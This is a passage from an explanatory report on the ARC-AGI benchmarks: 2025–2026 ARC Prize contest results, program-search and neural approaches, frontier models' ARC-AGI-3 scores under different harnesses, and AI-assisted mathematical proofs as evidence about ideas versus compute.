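Case and Danger describe this score as on par with the top three in the 2025 contest, at less than one five-thousandth of the cost. ARC Prize lists those three scores as 24.0, 16.5 and 12.6 percent, at $0.20 per puzzle, so AlexNot's result is close only to third place. The contest scores also come from private puzzles, while AlexNot's comes from public ones. ARC Prize chose the two sets to be similar in difficulty, so that a score on one should predict a score on the other. But AlexNot could still score lower on the private puzzles, because anyone can study the public ones while designing a system, and a developer who writes pattern-matchers by hand can unintentionally tailor them to those puzzles.

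The symbolic system AlexNot can process all 240 semi-private and private puzzles in under five minutes on the contest's hardware. That left Case and Danger plenty of time to run it alongside NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025. Together the two systems scored 31.53 percent on the Kaggle leaderboard, 7.5 points above NVARC's official 24.0 percent. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the live leaderboard uses the semi-private puzzles and NVARC's official score comes from the private ones. Measuring how much AlexNot adds would require running NVARC with and without it on the same puzzles.

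Neural networks can also be cheap to train. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It trained on the benchmark's own puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles but not the answers to those puzzles. It solved 44 percent of ARC-AGI-1's public test puzzles and 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2.

On the harder benchmark, AlexNot solved almost twice as large a share of the puzzles as Vakde's network. But Case and Danger gave AlexNot its knowledge as pattern-matchers, while the network had to learn everything from about 1,000 puzzles. Both systems show that clever design can solve some puzzles with almost no computation, though both fall far short of the 97.9 percent that Confluence Labs reported on ARC-AGI-2 with a large language model.

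### Programs that model a game

In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to gather evidence as well as explain it, so it must choose which experiments to run. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to build three descriptions of each game. The first is a set of notes in English that records tentative ideas, such as that an object's colour might matter. The second is a Python program that predicts what each action will do, which a planner uses to look for moves that reach the goal. The third is a tally of what happened each time the player tried an action on a type of object in a given situation.

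The tally helps the system decide what to try next. The priority of an experiment is

```
1 − (count of the most common result) / (1 + number of trials)
```

In the earlier example of a lamp that works only after a certain key press, clicking the lamp has a priority of 1 if the player has never tried it. If six clicks have all lit the lamp, the priority falls to 0.14. If three clicks lit it and three did nothing, the priority is 0.57. Mixed results point to a hidden cause, so the system looks for a difference between the two groups of clicks and uses it to revise the program.

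Opus 4.8 alone scored 1.5 percent on the 25 public games. With OPINE-World it scored 78.4 percent and finished 20 of them. Removing the tally lowered the score by 20.2 points, a large effect for such a simple statistic. The rest of the improvement comes from a combination of programs, planning, written notes and a division of labour between agents, so the comparison with the bare model can't show how much the programs alone contributed.

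In a smaller experiment, Courtis and colleagues removed the English notes and left only code. The system then needed more actions, more rounds of programming and more tokens early in the game. This is weak evidence against a strict preference for formal code, since the researchers ran this test on a single difficult game. It suggests that a system may need somewhere to keep an idea before it knows enough to write a program.

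They also excluded systems with much stronger language models from their main comparison. By their figures, GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored 4.6 times as high as Opus 4.8 alone, so they would have learned little about the harnesses by comparing ones built on the two models.

Newer models have made the distinction between neural and symbolic methods less clear. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 without a special adapter. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces posts in which ARC Prize reports that the model built compact symbolic descriptions of the games, including the lengths of moving parts and what each control did. Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural and symbolic methods, considers this a vindication. The example in the posts is shorthand that a computer could not run, but it appears to serve much the same purpose as OPINE-World's Python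 code, and the model produced it without a harness designed for that.

### Whether the gains carry beyond puzzles

Grid puzzles suit program search unusually well. A person designed each one around a compact rule, the examples contain no errors, and a computer can check a candidate program almost instantly. Pourcel and colleagues say that SOAR could work in other domains, but they tested it only on ARC-AGI.

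Hocquette and Cropper's text tasks, such as capitalizing people's names, are closer to everyday work. They come from examples that users posted on online forums. Popper solved 71 percent of them within an hour. BEN, a program-search system with built-in operations for text, solved 85 percent in one minute, although its developers measured this on different hardware. Program search can do useful work outside grids, but it did best when someone had already supplied the right operations.

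The differential equations that a version of AlexNot rediscovered are less like puzzles, since they came from physics, the life sciences and business. But rediscovery is easier than discovery, because the developers could choose cases where they knew a short equation existed. Singhal and colleagues used ordinary datasets, with no guarantee of a short equation, and program search had no clear advantage on them.

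In nearly all these experiments, the system started with a language that suited the problem. Ouellette chose GridCoder 2's operations, Hocquette and Cropper chose Popper's facts, and Case and Danger wrote AlexNot's pattern-matchers. SOAR and OPINE-World used Python, but with language models trained on vast amounts of human code. The results show that search is valuable once a suitable language exists. They provide much less evidence that a system could develop such a language efficiently in an unfamiliar field, which Ndea's plan for scientific discovery requires. Pang's growing library is a step in that direction, but its programs came from grid puzzles and were used to solve more of them.

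## Contests with a fixed computing budget

Few of these experiments gave rival methods the same computing power. The ARC Prize contests do, at least while an entry is running. Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, hosts them and runs every entry on the same hardware with the same time limit. The entrants have never seen the puzzles or games used in the test. Entries have no internet access, so they can't pass the work to a large laboratory's model. If AI is held back more by a lack of ideas than by a lack of computing power, a small team with a better method should do well under these conditions, and the best score should rise from year to year without a larger computing budget.

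### The rules

In the 2025 contest, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), each entry had 12 hours on four NVIDIA L4 graphics cards to solve 240 hidden puzzles, an average of three minutes each. ARC Prize (2025) valued this computing power at about $50, or roughly 20 cents a puzzle, and said it was double the 2024 allowance. Entrants had to publish their code before they learned their final score.

The ARC-AGI-2 contest kept the same limits in 2026 but changed its largest prize, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offered for the best written account of a solution, with a separate bonus for accuracy. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* promised $700,000 for a perfect score in a separate contest on ARC-AGI-3. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a paper by one of the entrants, gives that contest's limits as one graphics card and nine hours.

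| Contest | Hardware | Time | Largest prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, ARC-AGI-1 | About half the 2025 computing power | | $600,000 for 85% |
| 2025, ARC-AGI-2 | Four L4 cards | 12 hours | $700,000 for 85% |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-2 | Four L4 cards | 12 hours | $275,000 for the best write-up, $150,000 for 85% |
| 2026, ARC-AGI-3 | One RTX Pro 6000 card | 9 hours | $700,000 for 100% |

These limits cover the computing power an entry uses to solve the puzzles, but not the computing power used to build it. An entrant can train a network for months beforehand, or download one that a large company trained, if its licence allows sharing and it fits on the graphics cards.

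### How neural networks overtook program search

Program search won the early contests. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that the best entries in Kaggle's first ARC competition, in 2020, mostly searched for programs in a domain-specific language, and that scores then rose only slowly for several years. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) puts scores from that period at roughly 20 to 30 percent on ARC-AGI-1. In 2024, several neural networks with a few billion weights passed 40 percent.

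Their main advantage was test-time training. If a puzzle has three examples, the system can hide each output in turn and practise predicting it from the other two examples, which gives it three practice puzzles. Rotating and mirroring the grids in all eight possible ways makes 24, and swapping colours makes many more. Gradient descent on these puzzles adapts the network's weights to the puzzle's rule before the network attempts the test grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) credits Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman with the first use that the organisers saw, in 2023.

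The contest also had a prize for papers, which rewarded new concepts regardless of score. In 2024, first place went to a paper on combining written programs with direct prediction of the grid. Third place went to Bonnet, who now works at Ndea, and Macfarlane for a design that compresses a program into one block of numbers. The judges still rewarded ideas from program synthesis, though it no longer produced the top scores.

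Most of the progress then failed to carry over to ARC-AGI-2. McGovern reports that the previous year's methods scored in the low single digits on the new puzzles, and that language models far too large for the contest did little better.

### The 2025 winners

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. NVARC won with 24.03 percent on the private puzzles, followed by the ARChitects with 16.53 percent and MindsAI with 12.64 percent. Fourth place scored only 6.67 percent, so the methods performed very differently even on identical hardware.

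NVARC consisted of two researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, who fine-tuned a model with four billion weights. They started from the ARChitects' winning 2024 design, which used test-time training, and added a large amount of synthetic data, meaning computer-generated puzzles. Such puzzles provide far more training examples than the public training set. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another entry under the same limits, which used more than 2.3 million synthetic puzzles for a model with only about 200 million weights.

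The ARChitects had meanwhile replaced their design. Most language models write a grid one cell at a time and can't revise earlier cells. The new network starts with hidden cells, fills them in over several passes and feeds its answer back in for revision. It also scores each candidate answer on several versions of the puzzle, such as rotated or mirrored ones, because a correct answer should score well on all of them. MindsAI, the team of Cole and Osman, combined test-time training with predictions from many altered copies of each puzzle.

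Two people beat more than 1,400 teams at a running cost of 20 cents per puzzle. This fits the view that good ideas matter more than big computers, but the 20 cents excludes the computation used to pre-train the model, make the synthetic puzzles and train on them. A team can even have a much larger model write its synthetic puzzles without that counting against the contest budget.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

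The first paper prize of 2025 went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which has seven million weights, less than one five-hundredth as many as NVARC's main model. It works by revising its own answer:

1. TRM starts with the puzzle, a first guess at the answer and a block of numbers that serves as working notes.
2. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the notes themselves.
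3. It uses the notes to revise the answer.
4. It repeats the second and third steps up to 16 times.

TRM uses the same small network throughout. It gets its depth by reusing a few layers, whereas a conventional network stacks many layers, each with its own weights. During training, gradient descent corrects the answer after each round of revision, so the network learns to improve a poor guess. TRM reached 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC's winning entry also contained components based on TRM (ARC Prize, 2025).

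A small network can still need a lot of computation, because training may run it millions of times. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) compares TRM with VARC, another family of neural solvers, while varying how many altered puzzles each one trains on and how many examples it processes in total. The number of examples processed during test-time training consistently affected performance. According to the paper, differences in such budgets make it hard to tell whether one system beats another because of its design or its training resources. Such experiments can take tens or hundreds of GPU-hours, while a full run in the 2025 contest used at most 48. TRM is good evidence that a new design can work with fewer weights, but weaker evidence that it reduces computation.

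CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, won the third paper prize and bears more directly on Ndea's plan. It applies minimum description length, the same principle as symbolic descent, but doesn't write programs. For each puzzle, it starts a new network with 76,000 random weights and uses gradient descent to find the weights that describe the puzzle in the fewest bits. The network has no pre-training and sees no other puzzles. CompressARC solved 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and about 4 percent of ARC-AGI-2.

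CompressARC took around 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card, so 240 puzzles would take about 80 hours on that card. Its result supports Chollet's view that short descriptions generalise from very little data. It also weakens his case for symbolic code, since gradient descent found useful short descriptions without it.

### Where explicit program search placed

None of the top three entries in 2025 relied mainly on searching for program code. Barbadillo, who built Omni-ARC and wrote a paper on combining search with learning, came fifth with 6.53 percent. Explicit program search did much better in the paper prize, where SOAR came second and Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang were among the runners-up.

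Chollet and colleagues describe the contest more favourably to program synthesis. They treat a network's weights as a program and test-time training as a way of refining it, which would make NVARC related to Pang's Python system. The comparison shows what the methods share, but on this definition almost any neural network that adapts to a task counts as program synthesis. Ndea is betting more narrowly on symbolic code that a computer can execute exactly, and NVARC's success does not support that bet.

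Outside the contest, Berman's and Pang's systems scored slightly higher on the semi-private puzzles than NVARC did on the private ones, but both used commercial language models that the contest excludes. Pang's system cost about 20 times as much per puzzle as a contest entry, and Berman's about 150 times.

Trelis explains in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* why this approach struggled within the budget. The team had a language model write Python programs for each puzzle, and used computation either to sample more programs or to have the model revise earlier ones. On ARC-AGI-2, revising programs never beat sampling more. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each doubling produced about the same gain. Trelis estimates that revision becomes worthwhile only after hundreds or thousands of samples per puzzle, more than a model with four billion weights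 can produce on the contest's hardware in 12 hours.

A small budget at run time therefore favours systems that do most of their work in advance, as a pretrained network does, over systems that search after they see the puzzle. NVARC's victory shows that neural methods made better use of three minutes per puzzle, but program search might have done as well with three hours. Symbolic search that takes little computing could also help within the limits, as AlexNot's combined entry with NVARC suggests.

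### The ARC-AGI-3 milestone prizes

The 2026 contests began on 25 March. For ARC-AGI-3, the organisers added milestone prizes in June and September for teams that published their work midway. ARC Prize announced three winners for the June milestone, all of which ran pretrained open models on the contest's hardware.

Tufa Labs came first with The Duck, the only winner in which the model writes code. It ran Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion weights, and kept deleting the oldest messages so that a long game wouldn't fill the model's memory. Reki came second with Gemma 4, which has 31 billion weights. That system shows the model pictures of recent frames and asks for the next one to four actions, and a fixed rule stops it from clicking on types of object that have never responded. The third winner, forge, works similarly but can also generate several candidate actions and have a separate component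 choose between them, though its best run had these additions switched off.

Like The Duck, forge therefore did best with a simple harness around a capable model. Two entries are too few to establish a general rule, but they fit Sutton's bitter lesson better than they fit the hope that clever design would make up for a weak model.

The hardware still forced entrants to think about efficiency. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* identifies the limiting factors as how fast the card generates text and how much past play it can hold in memory. ARC Prize supplied a template built on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but warned that the model ran slowly and advised entrants to use it only for selected decisions.

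### The final results of 2026

On 4 December 2026, the organisers announced that four teams had passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2's private puzzles, as Faisal reported. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won with 91.25 percent, and Tufa Labs came second. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also received the Grand Prize. On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs came first with 72.56 percent and Fields Model came second. Nobody claimed the $700,000 for a perfect score. The two contests drew 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries.

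Between the two years, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03 to 91.25 percent while the hardware and the time limit stayed the same, so more computing power at run time can't explain the rise. Chen's result also came within five points of the 95.8 percent that ARC Prize's *Results* (2026) lists for OpenAI's unrestricted GPT-6.2. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that the main obstacle to the required accuracy was engineering, but that reaching it efficiently still needed "fundamental science and new ideas". If they were right, researchers found those ideas within 11 months.

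Better open models offer another explanation. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates how many tokens Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model with 27 billion weights, can generate within the contest's limits. On the four cards it generates about 490 tokens per second, or 21 million in 12 hours. That allows 62,000 tokens for each of about 340 test grids, enough for one long attempt at every grid but not for two. Entrants in 2026 could therefore run a reasoning model almost seven times the size of NVARC's. They benefited from the computing power that the model's developer had used to train it, just as Poetiq does with commercial models.

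Fitting such a model into the budget also required efficient methods. The same calculation assumes that the model stores its working memory at reduced precision and predicts several tokens at once. Without such methods, it could do less reasoning within the budget. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, but that description is too broad to show how much either contributed.

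The best sign that ideas mattered is a model further down the table, which has 76 million weights and scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Its developers trained it from scratch, and it is about one-fiftieth the size of NVARC's model. It still scored almost 12 points higher, though on a different set of hidden puzzles. Its training data could have come from a larger model, however, and the contest does not limit the computation used in training.

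The first paper prize of 2026 also went to work that changes how a model is used without changing its weights. Alexis Fox and co-authors give a model a complete record of what it has seen and done and let it search that record with code. The Duck handled the same memory problem by deleting old messages.

Because the winners had to publish their code, researchers can now test the two explanations by running Chen's system with an open model from 2025 and NVARC's method with one from 2026. If most of the gain came from the method, the contest would be strong evidence for the importance of ideas. If it came from the model, the next question would be how the model's developer had improved it.

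## Frontier models on the tests Ndea's founders proposed

The Kaggle contests limit computing power, but a large laboratory can spend as much as it likes on a model. If present methods lack some basic idea, spending more shouldn't be enough to pass the right test. Chollet and Knoop have proposed two such tests. The first, from their definition of AGI, is whether a system can learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do. The second is independent invention, which Ndea's launch essay names as the goal. Frontier models passed the first test in September 2026, at least in the form the founders had given it. The evidence on the second is more mixed, though much stronger than a year earlier.

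### How ARC-AGI-3 fell

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best frontier model scored 0.5 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation released its games, which come without instructions, in March 2026. The table shows scores on the semi-private games from then on, taken from ARC Prize's results and Faisal's report on ARC Prize's December announcement.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
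|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The early models often detected the relevant details but couldn't turn them into rules. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays from two models that scored below 0.5%. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined the two facts into a plan for copying the target picture. In another game, it passed the first level in 37 moves with the incorrect theory that a click teleported its character, then got stuck on the second level with the same theory.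 GPT-5.5 was more likely to describe the right rule, but then moved on to other guesses, such as Tetris or Pong. The foundation concluded that Opus compressed its observations into a wrong theory and GPT-5.5 failed to compress them at all.

The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between turns. In the standard harness, every company's model gets the same minimal interface and sees its last reply on the next turn, but loses any private reasoning it doesn't write down. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's maker. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the older parts of a long conversation, which OpenAI calls compaction.

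OpenAI had already tried this on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled by how badly the model did on the games, since it had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

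ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
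| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than at maximum effort without the adapter. The run with the adapter also cost less. In both harnesses the highest effort was the cheapest, probably because a stuck model keeps making moves, each of which costs money, until it reaches the foundation's limit of five times the human baseline. Astra's problem in the standard harness was therefore the loss of its earlier reasoning rather than too little spending at run time, and a change in software design fixed it.

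The adapter doesn't explain the whole rise. Sol scored 7.8 percent on the semi-private games and 13.3 percent on the public ones, so tripling either score gives 40 percent or less. The most widely shared comparison, 99.9 percent for Astra against 7.8 for Sol, took its scores from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent and Sol 7.8, which is still an eightfold improvement in under two months.

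ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and no model has done so yet. The adapter seems fairer for comparing AI with people, though, because people don't forget the reasoning behind each move as soon as they make it.

### Astra and the human testers

The human baseline comes from tests on members of the public in San Francisco, who saw each game once and had one attempt at it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average.

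This baseline slightly overstates how well people do, because it leaves out everyone who failed a level. The foundation's figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 wins in 342 attempts, or 42 percent. Two of 14 players finished the game bp35, and all ten players finished r11l. The foundation says people can solve every game, meaning that at least two testers finished each one. Astra finished nearly all the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones, so it was both more likely to finish than a typical tester and quicker.

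ARC Prize now describes frontier models as almost binary, in that once a model understands how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, the foundation had wrongly expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could solve the games.

Chollet's 2019 definition also takes into account what a system knew and practised beforehand. Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read, though adult testers also have decades of experience. If OpenAI also trained Astra on many similar games, its few moves in a new one would be less impressive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the two harness settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but that doesn't cover the training data.

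People are still cheaper than Astra. Astra's best run on the 55 semi-private games cost about $342 a game, and its run in the standard harness cost about $475 a game. ARC Prize says it paid testers $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt, plus $5 for each win. Its study of the testers puts the base pay at roughly $130, or $14.44 per attempt. Testers lost more than half their attempts on the public games, so each solved game cost $35 to $39. By this estimate, Astra cost nine or ten times as much per solved game.

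In a much harsher comparison, ARC Prize also prices the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain at 0.067 cents per game, about half a million times less than Astra's bill. But Astra's price includes hardware and any profit OpenAI makes, while the brain's figure leaves out the food, schooling and years it took to develop that brain. Neither comparison changes the result on learning from few moves, but both show that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one kind of efficiency.

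### Astra's notation and its solvers

Astra's notes in the standard harness help explain how it differed from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It tracked each game in a shorthand that it made up as it played. In the game s5i5, which has moving parts of adjustable length, the note `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` lists three changes, in order, to the parts with colours 8 and 10. Another note, `14+=(59,11)`, records which cell to click to perform an operation on part 14. In a different game, `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` records the player's position, that it carries nothing and that it faces west.

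The shorthand has named operations, values for them to act on and a fixed order, much like a small domain-specific language. But ARC Prize calls it algebraic shorthand rather than a full programming language, and Astra has to interpret its own notes. The shorthand is therefore closer to the written instructions that Chollet saw in OpenAI's o3 than to the formal code Ndea wants.

The notes are also indirect evidence of how Astra reached its best score. The standard harness strongly favors compact writing because only the notes carry over from one turn to the next. Astra scored far higher with the adapter, but even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves. Astra may use a similar symbolic model with the adapter, or it may track the game in some other way.

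When Astra could run code, it wrote real programs. ARC Prize tested it in PRO-LONG, the prize-winning harness that lets a model use code to search a full record of its play. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that adding this record to an ordinary coding agent raised the scores of several frontier models, all older than Astra, by an average of 18 percentage points on the public games. Giving the agent note-taking tools as well added little.

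In PRO-LONG, Astra built a separate set of tools for each game, including programs that read the board, simulate the rules and search for a plan. For tu93, a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then one to handle combat and another to predict the patrols' movements. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened.

This comes close to two steps of Ndea's plan, since the model assembles a program for a new problem and checks it against the evidence. Ndea also wants a library that carries useful pieces from one problem to the next, but Fox and colleagues start every game with an empty workspace, so PRO-LONG can't show whether Astra's tools would make the next game easier. Claude Fable 5 had already worked this way in PRO-LONG before Astra, writing a script that replayed all its past moves through a simulated game to find errors in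 the rules. ARC Prize adds that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so results from this harness reflect both the model and its tools.

### Scale or missing ideas

These results could mean that larger-scale neural training produced program-like models without anyone designing them in. The standard harness gives this some support, because the model is told little more than that it is playing a game and should win, with no mention of symbols, rules or notation. ARC Prize had also seen similar notes from other models, and considers Astra's remarkable for their precision and density. That looks more like an improvement in an existing ability than a new mechanism.

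On the rival reading, the large laboratories found the missing ideas. Retained reasoning is one, and there may be others in how OpenAI trained Astra. The company attributes the model to "years of research and big bets" on several stages of training. The foundation predicted in *ARC-AGI-3* that good ideas from harnesses would move into the models themselves. Its example was chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as outside software wrapped around GPT-3 and ended up inside OpenAI's o1. Something similar may be happening with memory. When OpenAI launched Astra, it added an experimental feature to its coding tool that keeps earlier parts of a long session searchable, much like the log in PRO-LONG.

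A third possibility is that OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games. The foundation suspected similar training on the older puzzles after Gemini 3 Deep Think used their colour numbering without being told it. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra mentions no comparable clue, but results on other benchmarks leave room for suspicion. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) notes that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its general index, the same as Sol, although the research group Epoch AI ranked Astra first across more than 50 benchmarks. An eightfold gain on one test and none on a broad index might mean that Astra's new skill is narrow, or that the index, which covers knowledge, coding and reading, contains little that requires exploration.

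Most smaller and open models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3, which at first seems to favour scale:

| Model | Company | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | DeepSeek | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 57.5% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 83.9% | 72.4% |
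| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 89.2% | 35.0% |

Anthropic released Haiku 5.5 nine days after Sonnet 5.5 and presumably knew the same methods when it made both. The 70-point gap between their scores suggests that a good method isn't enough if the model is too small. Sonnet 5.5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 5, an earlier model from Anthropic's larger line, which suggests that something other than size improved over the summer.

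Neither comparison isolates the effect of model size, because training, data and harness vary along with it. ARC Prize's table doesn't list the harness used for each score, and the harness alone made a 48-point difference for Gemini 4 Argon. Smaller models also tend to get less training, and a company may withhold from an open model the methods or data it uses in its best one. The low scores are therefore consistent with small models lacking either computing power or ideas.

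The 2026 contest shows that the low scores in the table can be improved. Tufa Labs' winning ARC-AGI-3 entry ran on one graphics card and scored far above any open model in the table, though its score comes from the private games. Some of the difference must come from the team's added training, a better harness or both.

Both main readings count against the strongest claim in Ndea's launch essay, that incremental improvements to deep learning won't lead to AGI. Whatever OpenAI changed, it kept a large language model trained by gradient descent, and that model learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. The results are more consistent with the founders' view that a capable system has to build compact symbolic models and revise them against the evidence, as Astra seems to do.

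### Independent invention

Ndea's second goal, invention, requires a system to find something nobody knew. Games with hidden rules don't test this, because somebody wrote the rules. In 2026, the clearest examples of invention by AI systems came from mathematics.

Astra launched in September with two results on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that figure to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved a bound on unusually large gaps between primes, changing a term that had stood for more than 80 years.

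Larger results followed. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can improve even slightly on the standard approximations unless P equals NP. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the primes are spread along the number line.

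These proofs counter Knoop's June 2025 complaint about the lack of new ideas from language models. Producing them also resembles program synthesis. A proof in Lean, the proof-checking language, is code, and the checker accepts or rejects it exactly, as a synthesis system does with a candidate program. The theorem takes the place of the input-output examples. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic later used Claude to cut the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The first version that passed the check was therefore more than 200 times as long as it needed to be, and finding a correct program was a separate task from finding a short one.

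In its December announcement, as Faisal reports it, the foundation said that frontier AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. It cited the Riemann proof and an OpenAI proof about the forced Navier-Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force. It said both proofs rely on the abilities ARC-AGI-3 requires: finding goals, planning, remembering and exploring. The foundation still sees an "invention gap" on tasks that require genuinely new ideas.

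Mathematics meets both of the conditions for automation that *ARC-AGI-3* gives: good knowledge of the field and an exact way to check answers. But "exhaustively" undersells a proof that contains a construction no specialist had thought of. If such a construction isn't a new idea, it is hard to see what evidence the foundation would accept. A narrower version of the foundation's claim is easier to defend. People had posed all these problems, some of them long ago, and Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. The proofs show that AI can invent the means to a goal that people have set. They give much less evidence about whether it can choose a worthwhile question, or form a concept whose value no proof checker can confirm.

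AI agents have done worse on tasks where nothing can check the answer exactly. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked as independent researchers for six days, with $3,000 each. They reviewed the literature, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. The papers received scores of reject and strong reject. The experiment predates Astra's release, and models have improved quickly since, so it may understate what agents can do now. Marcus nevertheless expected Astra to follow the same pattern, doing its best work in fields where answers are easy to verify and having plenty of trouble in open-ended ones.

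### How the founders and their foundation responded

Chollet responded to Astra by bringing forward his forecast for AGI. He said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, according to Pixel Magazine. The concession is notable because he designed the benchmark and runs a laboratory premised on the limits of deep learning. However, the pace of progress alone doesn't show whether the frontier laboratories achieved it through ideas or computing power.

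Knoop was more guarded, writing that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. ARC Prize likewise called Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, went furthest, saying in a statement for OpenAI's launch that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. But it also emphasized low AI scores as evidence that AGI had not arrived. It opened its study of human testers with that claim and called the data "the receipt". If a wide gap between people and AI on these games was evidence that AGI was missing, closing the gap must count as evidence, though not proof, that AGI is nearer.

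ARC Prize's list of what remains untested begins with the limits of the games. They are small and follow fixed rules, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Each also has a definite goal, even if the player has to discover it. Real work often lacks both fixed rules and a definite goal. The foundation is therefore considering how to measure open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes better AI systems, and it plans to focus ARC-AGI-4 on the invention gap.

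## Studies of how much AI progress comes from ideas and how much from compute

Some researchers have tried to separate the effects of ideas and computing power across the field by estimating algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the compute needed for a fixed result. If last year's methods needed 100 units of compute to train a model to a certain standard and this year's need 25, efficiency has risen fourfold. A laboratory that also uses five times as much hardware can train a model that would have taken 20 times last year's compute with the old methods. Researchers call this combined figure effective compute.

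Effective compute measures ideas and hardware on the same scale, but only for results that the old methods could have reached with enough compute. No multiplier can describe an idea that makes possible something the old methods could never do. Ndea's founders had this kind of idea in mind when they ruled out reaching AGI through incremental improvements.

### Estimates from published models

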